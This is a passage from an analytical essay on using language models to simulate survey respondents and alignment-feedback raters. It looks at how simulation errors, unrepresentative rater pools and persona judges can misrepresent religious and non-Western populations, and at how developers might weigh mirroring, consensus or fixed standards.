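Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro survey Africa and Latin America, and GlobalOpinionQA collects questions from international surveys. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a model estimate as informative as 15 interviews has a typical error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for a simple random sample of 1,000 people. Adding the model to a 1,000-person African survey would therefore save around 15 interviews, or 1.5% of the fieldwork.

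Where no survey exists, a model's estimate that is as good as 15 interviews is better than nothing. But another population's real answer to the same question is free to use, and on average it was as good as interviewing 10 respondents, which beat every open-weight model in the study. A researcher with no data on one country might do nearly as well by using a neighboring country's answers instead of a model's estimate, at least where the two countries have similar beliefs.

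The savings are also smallest where models are most accurate. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a May 2026 report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), notes that online panels are already fairly cheap, and that the populations that cost most to reach are likely to be the ones that models simulate worst (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). An agency could save a lot of money by not sending interviewers to a remote district in Chad, but simulated answers would probably be much less accurate there than in Ohio.

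### Errors that nobody can see

The main argument against synthetic respondents is that their errors may be largest where human data are scarcest, which is also where those errors are hardest to detect.

Most of the evidence suggests that language models simulate Western populations more faithfully than non-Western ones. *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang) found that ChatGPT simulated World Values Survey respondents better in Western, English-speaking and developed countries. Claude Fable 5.2's low worth scores on the African and Latin American surveys suggest that the gap persists in much stronger models. However, the small models that Sinacola and colleagues tested predicted individual Latin Americans slightly better than North Americans.

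Checking one model against another is a poor substitute for a human survey because models share most of their errors. When the best of the sixteen models missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen was about as informative as 25 survey respondents, barely more than the best model alone. A model's good record on other questions is also limited evidence that it will be accurate on a new one, because the worst tenth of questions produced half of the best model's squared error. Belief in spirits could easily fall in that tenth for a particular country, and researchers would have to survey people there to find out.

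Interviewing some people would endanger them or the interviewer. This is a stronger argument for simulation than cost, because a larger budget would not remove the danger. The Egyptian survey left out a question about party vote to protect participants. A researcher could have simulated the missing answers without putting anyone at risk, but could not have checked them. Simulated answers about unbelief in a country that punishes it would be just as hard to check. Simulation can help researchers form hypotheses about such people, but it can't help them tell a good hypothesis from a stereotype. If an agency acts on a wrong guess, it can still hurt the people the guess describes.

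### A public that cannot object

Verian, a company that surveys people for public bodies, argues that research informing policy or democratic decisions needs the legitimacy of real human responses. This objection would apply even to an accurate model. Answering a survey gives people a small part in a decision that affects them, which they lose if a model answers in their place.

Some of the same criticism applies to ordinary surveys. A questionnaire with fixed options also keeps people from raising new issues, and officials can ignore human answers as easily as synthetic ones. But people can refuse a question, complain that it makes no sense or tell the interviewer about a problem the survey left out. The many Japanese adults who gave Pew no answer about karma, for instance, revealed something about the question itself. Asking a model for open-ended answers doesn't necessarily make up for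 this. In the study by Prama and colleagues, simulated Bangladeshis wrote less about violence and corruption than real ones did.

Models also lack information about events after their training. This seems less serious than it sounds, at least for the countries best represented in their training data. On 250 questions from polls taken after all sixteen models finished training, the models' answers were worth between 7 and 49 respondents, more than on the older surveys. But those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, so they don't show that a model's answers would reflect a sudden loss of trust in Ethiopian clergy.

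### What an error would cost

The strength of these arguments depends on how the synthetic answers are used. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, filling gaps in human data, and replacing human respondents, which they consider especially risky.

Errors by synthetic respondents do the least harm when researchers are drafting questions. Researchers can run a synthetic respondent through a questionnaire hundreds of times and discover, for example, that everyone who answers "no religion" gets stuck in a loop. This test can find such faults even if the simulated answers don't reflect how many people believe in God. If it flags a problem that doesn't exist, the researcher loses a few minutes.

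Finding questions that people misunderstand is harder. A model that easily interpreted Pew's abstract question about whether anything exists beyond the natural world would probably not have revealed that the wording might confuse some Filipinos. A synthetic pretest can therefore precede a pilot with local people but can't replace it.

Filling gaps is riskier, because invented answers end up in the final estimate. It can work well if the model has real results from the same survey. For 20 subgroups in the American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 27 members of the group by itself and 163 once it saw the overall result. Much of this gain comes from simple arithmetic:

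group estimate = real overall result + (model's group prediction − model's overall prediction)

Suppose a model predicts that 75% of all Sri Lankans and 30% of Sri Lankan Muslims believe in reincarnation, and both figures are 13 points too high. The correction adds the model's predicted difference between Muslims and the whole population to the real overall figure of 62%. This gives 62 + (30 − 75) = 17% for Muslims, which is exactly right. The correction fails if the model understates the difference. If it had predicted 60% for Muslims, the corrected estimate would be 47%, which is 30 points too high. Nobody has tested the method on religious minorities in Asia.

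A more common mistake would be to add synthetic respondents to a dataset and count them as people. If an average combines n people with a model worth r, and gives the model the weight of w people, then the result is worth

(n + w)² / (n + w²/r)

respondents. With 100 people and a model worth 15, the best weight is 15, and the result is worth 115. If a researcher instead adds 1,000 synthetic respondents at full weight, the result is worth about 18. The synthetic answers have then destroyed most of the value of the 100 interviews, although the dataset looks eleven times as large.

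Researchers planning a survey do better to ask some people every question than to leave some questions entirely to a model. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding Claude Fable 5.2's estimates was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half of the questions and having the model estimate the rest. Having some human data on every question also lets researchers correct the model's bias, as Krsteski and colleagues did with small samples.

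Replacing a survey removes this safeguard. Rothschild and colleagues warn that wholly synthetic data can look plausible while misstating what people think and how their opinions fit together. They consider models especially limited on marginalized groups, culturally specific concepts and emotionally charged topics, partly because developers train public models to avoid controversial positions. Questions about a religious minority's beliefs can involve all three. The report presents its authors' views and is not official AAPOR policy.

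A month later, AAPOR's members adopted firmer rules. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings. Researchers who include AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion must identify them, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. They should not use "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI. The code also requires researchers to use only methods they judge fit for the purpose and to take all reasonable steps to make sure their results are reliable and valid. Researchers would find that hard to do in a synthetic study of Egyptian opinion without interviewing some Egyptians.

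## Whose views enter alignment feedback

Alignment feedback consists of judgments of a model's answers, made by people or by models, that developers use in training. A synthetic survey that misjudges Egyptian opinion may mislead one ministry, but if a developer uses similarly simulated people to provide alignment feedback, their errors can affect everyone who uses the trained model.

### From a comparison to a model's behavior

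Suppose a user asks how to cope with a father's death, and a model writes two answers. Answer A suggests friends and a therapist. Answer B suggests a priest or imam as well. A rater picks the better one. After collecting thousands of such choices on many prompts, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives a common formula for this step:

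P(raters prefer A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers, and only their difference matters. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score should be higher than B's by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons.

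Suppose 65% of raters are religious, and 30% of them prefer option A to option B, compared with 80% of the other raters. Support for A is 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 47.5%, so A loses. If the developer replaces the raters with simulated ones that match the non-religious raters exactly but choose A 45% of the time when simulating religious raters, support for A becomes 0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 57.25%, and A wins. The simulation overstates religious raters' support for A by 15 points, but an error of four points would have been enough to change the winner.

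Training can then turn this error of about 10 points in overall support into a 68-point difference in how often the model gives answer A. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training reaches its optimum with a penalty of strength β, the odds of answer A become exp((a − b)/β). With β at 0.1, the real raters would produce a model that gives answer A 27% of the time, while the simulated raters would produce one that gives it 95% of the time.

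Recruiting too few religious raters can distort the result in the same way, even without simulation. If only 40% of the human raters were religious, A would get 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 60% and win, even though every rater answered honestly.

Elle tested seven open reward models from 2023 for such leanings by having them score the answer options in American opinion surveys. The overall match between the scores and people's answers depended mostly on the reward model. But the order of the demographic groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, while some religious groups were matched less closely than people on low incomes. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group did little to improve the match.

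Elle considers the consistent order worrying because training depends on which answers score higher. The order may not carry over fully to the trained models, however. Ryan and colleagues had found that Starling, whose reward model was one of the seven, did not adopt that reward model's ranking of countries.

### When a model does the judging

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also have models judge answers. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A model uses those principles to criticize and revise its own answers, then chooses the answer in each pair that fits them better. These choices train a reward model just as human choices would, so people no longer judge each answer.

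*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that using written principles to judge answers is more transparent than relying on crowdworkers, because the public can read and debate the principles. How a model applies them is less transparent. For instance, if a principle favors the answer that shows more respect for the user's faith, the judging model has to work out what a Sri Lankan Muslim would find respectful, and models often get this kind of simulation wrong. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

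A developer can also give the judge a persona prompt so that it rates text as a particular group of people would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The study compared their ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people, grouped by gender, age, race and education.

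Without a persona, every instruction-tuned model (one with further training to follow instructions) matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than less educated ones. A persona often made things worse. When the researchers told these models to answer as a Black rater, the match with real Black raters fell by 0.033 on the representativeness score, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings changed as follows:

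| Raters and task | How far people in the group differ from the average | How far the persona moved instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, showed one for women that did not exist, and reversed the direction of one for Asian raters. Larger models matched people better overall, but adding personas helped them no more than it helped smaller models.

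In base models, personas improved the match for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a likely source of the problem. Without personas, though, these models rated comments as too offensive in general. Personas tended to lower those ratings whichever group they named, so the improvement may not reflect better knowledge of the groups.

No published test appears to compare model judges with human raters grouped by religion. If religious labels work like racial ones, a model prompted to judge as a Muslim might take offense more often than Muslims do, but that is a guess. Evidence from outside the West is also thin. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) checked GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B against human annotators in several languages. Agreement typically exceeded 85%, including in Arabic and Turkish, but was lower and more variable in Igbo. The judges only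 had to decide whether a reply complied with a request or refused it, so this agreement does not show that they can predict whether Egyptians, for example, would approve of a refusal.

The wording of the persona could matter too, since Chae and colleagues found that different prompts shrank or inflated the differences between countries.

### The people behind the ratings

Early feedback came from very few people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) compares the raters in five early studies by gender, age, ethnicity and education, but not religion. In one study by Anthropic, 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. The raters were not always Western, however. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for another study, and among the 19 who described themselves, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. But raters in such projects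 often apply a company's definition of a good answer, which limits how much of their own views they contribute.

PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built, was an attempt to do better. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Most of them went on to talk with some of 21 models about subjects of their own choosing and rate the replies on a sliding scale. The researchers encouraged them to raise subjects that were controversial or that reflected their values, and recorded each person's religion and country:

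| Religion | Participants | Country of birth | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 762 | United States | 338 |
| Christian | 487 | United Kingdom | 292 |
| Agnostic | 71 | South Africa | 91 |
| Jewish | 42 | Mexico | 69 |
| Muslim | 31 | Israel | 47 |
| Spiritual | 18 | Nigeria | 19 |
| Buddhist | 12 | India | 9 |
| Hindu | fewer than 10 | Indonesia | 3 |

Nobody in the sample was born in Thailand or Egypt, and 47 of the 50 people from the Middle East were born in Israel. Only about 40% of participants named a religion or called themselves spiritual. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leans toward White, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English. A researcher could give the 31 Muslims' ratings more weight, but so few people can't represent the differences between Muslims in Indonesia, Turkey and Nigeria.

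The choice of raters has consequences. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were White Americans, the average American in the study did slightly better than when the 100 were representative, but non-White participants did worse. A higher average can therefore hide a loss for a minority. The researchers didn't repeat the simulation with religious groups. They did find that seven religious and seven non-religious people had written near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, but individuals still differed over which replies they preferred.

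People can also contribute principles instead of ratings. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers did not select people by religion, and they excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

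To choose among these, the researchers used votes to sort participants into opinion groups, then multiplied together the share of each group that agreed:

consensus score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If we treat the religious and non-religious people in the invented example as the two groups, A scores 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 and B scores 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, so neither comes close to qualifying. A scores higher than B even though B has more supporters. Strong opposition from either group can block a popular statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

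A small religious minority gets much less protection. The sorting produced only two groups, based on people's votes rather than their identities. If 20 members of a minority all opposed a statement, they would lower agreement in a group of 700 by less than three percentage points.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The first model showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype and did equally well on language and math. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively, while the other tended to refuse. The stereotype test covers religious bias, such as assuming that a Muslim planted a bomb, but it doesn't measure whether Muslims find the model's advice acceptable.

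### Turning survey answers into feedback

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve the shortage of raters by using people who had already answered the World Values Survey or its European counterpart. Together, the two surveys had 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The first release covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, including India, Malaysia, Japan, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, Brazil and Venezuela.

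A language model used each respondent's demographic traits and a group of their related survey answers to write a question the person might ask a chatbot, an answer they should prefer and one they should reject. Another prompt expanded both chatbot answers to the length of a normal reply. In one question, a Zimbabwean asks whether it is acceptable to put elderly parents before military service. The process produced about 500,000 sets of a question and two answers. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 sets by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers.

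The survey respondents are real, but none of them saw the answers treated as their preferences. The prompt also required the model to take sides and not sound neutral, so a mild opinion in the survey could become a forceful argument in the training data.

The dataset is less useful for religion than for other values. Agarwal and colleagues kept questions about how people should behave and removed 18 of 59 question groups, including those on belief in God and attendance at services. They reasoned that such answers don't indicate what a model should recommend. That seems right when someone asks a model about bribery but doubtful when they ask about grief, because whether they expect to meet the dead again may determine which advice comforts them. The samples match each country by sex, age and education but not by religion. Even a representative sample of 100 Indians would include only about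 20 non-Hindus, divided among Muslims, Christians, Sikhs and others.

To test whether a model can learn from this data, the researchers trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. They compared each version's answers with its country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy, taken from an older survey of middle managers. The error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). GPT-5 Mini scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores against those of stronger models but not against the judgments of people in the five countries.

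The researchers asked people in three of the countries whether the original or the newly trained model gave answers more typical of their nation's values. Indian evaluators chose the newly trained model 72% of the time, Japanese evaluators 71%, and Brazilian evaluators 58%, though the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. Most of the Indian evaluators were men under 30, and the researchers showed them the prompts on which the two models differed most.

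The five trained models were also far too similar to one another, retaining only 18% of the differences between the countries' actual scores, or up to 30% with another training method. Feedback from a different population can move a model in the right direction while still leaving out most of what distinguishes that population.

### Consultations with religious communities

In 2026, AI companies began asking religious leaders for advice. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that about 15 religious thinkers met with Anthropic in late March to help refine Claude's constitution. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. The article doesn't mention Muslims or Buddhists, though its list may be incomplete. Nobody appears to have published a full breakdown of participants by religion or country.

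Around the start of May, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, according to CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organized it. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* reports plans for further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. These meetings could reach some of the people earlier feedback projects missed.

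The effect of these meetings is unclear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) says that religious and ethics leaders helped with Claude's constitution, but the available reports don't identify a passage that changed because of them. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic technology ethicist who took part, told Scientific American that participants wondered what anyone would do with the information. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?* reports that some Christians initially suspected Anthropic of looking for political allies. Green thought the company was sincere. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggested to Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge companies by their actions, whatever their intentions.

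Even sincere consultation with theologians differs from asking believers. Theologians can explain a tradition's moral reasoning, which may be just what the writers of a constitution need, but they are less reliable guides to what its members think. For example, a panel of Christian theologians would probably not have predicted how many Kenyan Christians believe in reincarnation.

### What the feedback should aim for

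Suppose a developer could find out exactly what every population thinks. People would still disagree about what a model should do with the information.

One view is that a model should mirror the population it serves. A company in California has no obvious right to correct the values of people in Zimbabwe, and a chatbot that treats their beliefs as errors could slowly change those beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues took a similar approach when they built their dataset. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the data include arguments for that position. They deliberately left others to decide how to handle such values.

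Mirroring becomes difficult when a population is divided, as Thais are about the afterlife. A chatbot could describe the range of beliefs or adapt to each user. In the invented example, giving religious users B and everyone else A would satisfy 73.5% of people (0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.80), compared with 52.5% if everyone got B. But this would require knowing or guessing each user's religion, and the 30% of religious people who prefer A would get the answer they like less. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge both this danger of stereotyping and the opposite danger of ignoring real differences between cultures.

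Others would look for terms that people with different beliefs can all accept. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair" rather than the true moral theory. People who dislike a principle might still accept it if the process for choosing it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. This seems the most promising approach for a single model that serves many religions, but people agree most easily on vague statements. Almost everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but this doesn't settle whether it should mention prayer to someone in mourning. Leaving religion out, as models mostly do in everyday advice, may seem fair to a secular user but not to a religious one.

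One could also argue that a model should keep some standards whatever the majority believes. Many of the principles in constitutional AI draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes the right to change one's religion. The case for such standards is strongest where a majority would harm a minority. In a country that punishes unbelief, a young woman who has stopped believing needs advice that protects her, even if most of her neighbors would want the chatbot to report her. One objection is that somebody has to choose the standards. In a May 2026 encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV argued against imposing algorithmic power from above, opaquely and unilaterally. A short list of rights that a company publishes and defends is less open to this objection than a long list of its preferences.

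These views are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. A model could refuse to help persecute anyone, follow widely accepted principles on most subjects, and adapt to the user's tradition when advising on a funeral. The hard disagreements are about which questions each approach should govern. For instance, some people consider a wife's obedience to her husband a religious duty, while others consider it a violation of equal rights. When Agarwal and colleagues trained models to match national values, the scores on gender equality hardly changed. They suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether a closer match would have been faithful representation or harmful bias.

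Accurate simulation matters whichever view is right. A model can't mirror Sri Lankan Muslims if it gives them the national rate of belief in reincarnation. Inaccurate simulation can also undermine a search for common terms. Suppose 60% of religious people and 90% of others accept a principle, for a consensus score of 0.54. If simulated religious people accept it 85% of the time, the score rises to 0.77, and the principle enters the constitution even though 40% of religious people reject it. Even a developer with firm standards needs to know whom those standards will offend and how to explain them. A chatbot that urges a man to take his medicine is more likely to persuade him if it takes into account his belief that a curse caused his illness. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* raises the related worry that safety training that suppresses spiritual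 belief may also make models worse at representing the interests of people who hold it.

But even an accurate simulation cannot show which of these views to adopt. Suppose it established that 47.5% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Three people who accept that figure could still train different models: one who wants to mirror the population might give A to those who prefer it, one looking for common terms might reject both answers, and one with a firm standard might give B to everyone or to no one.
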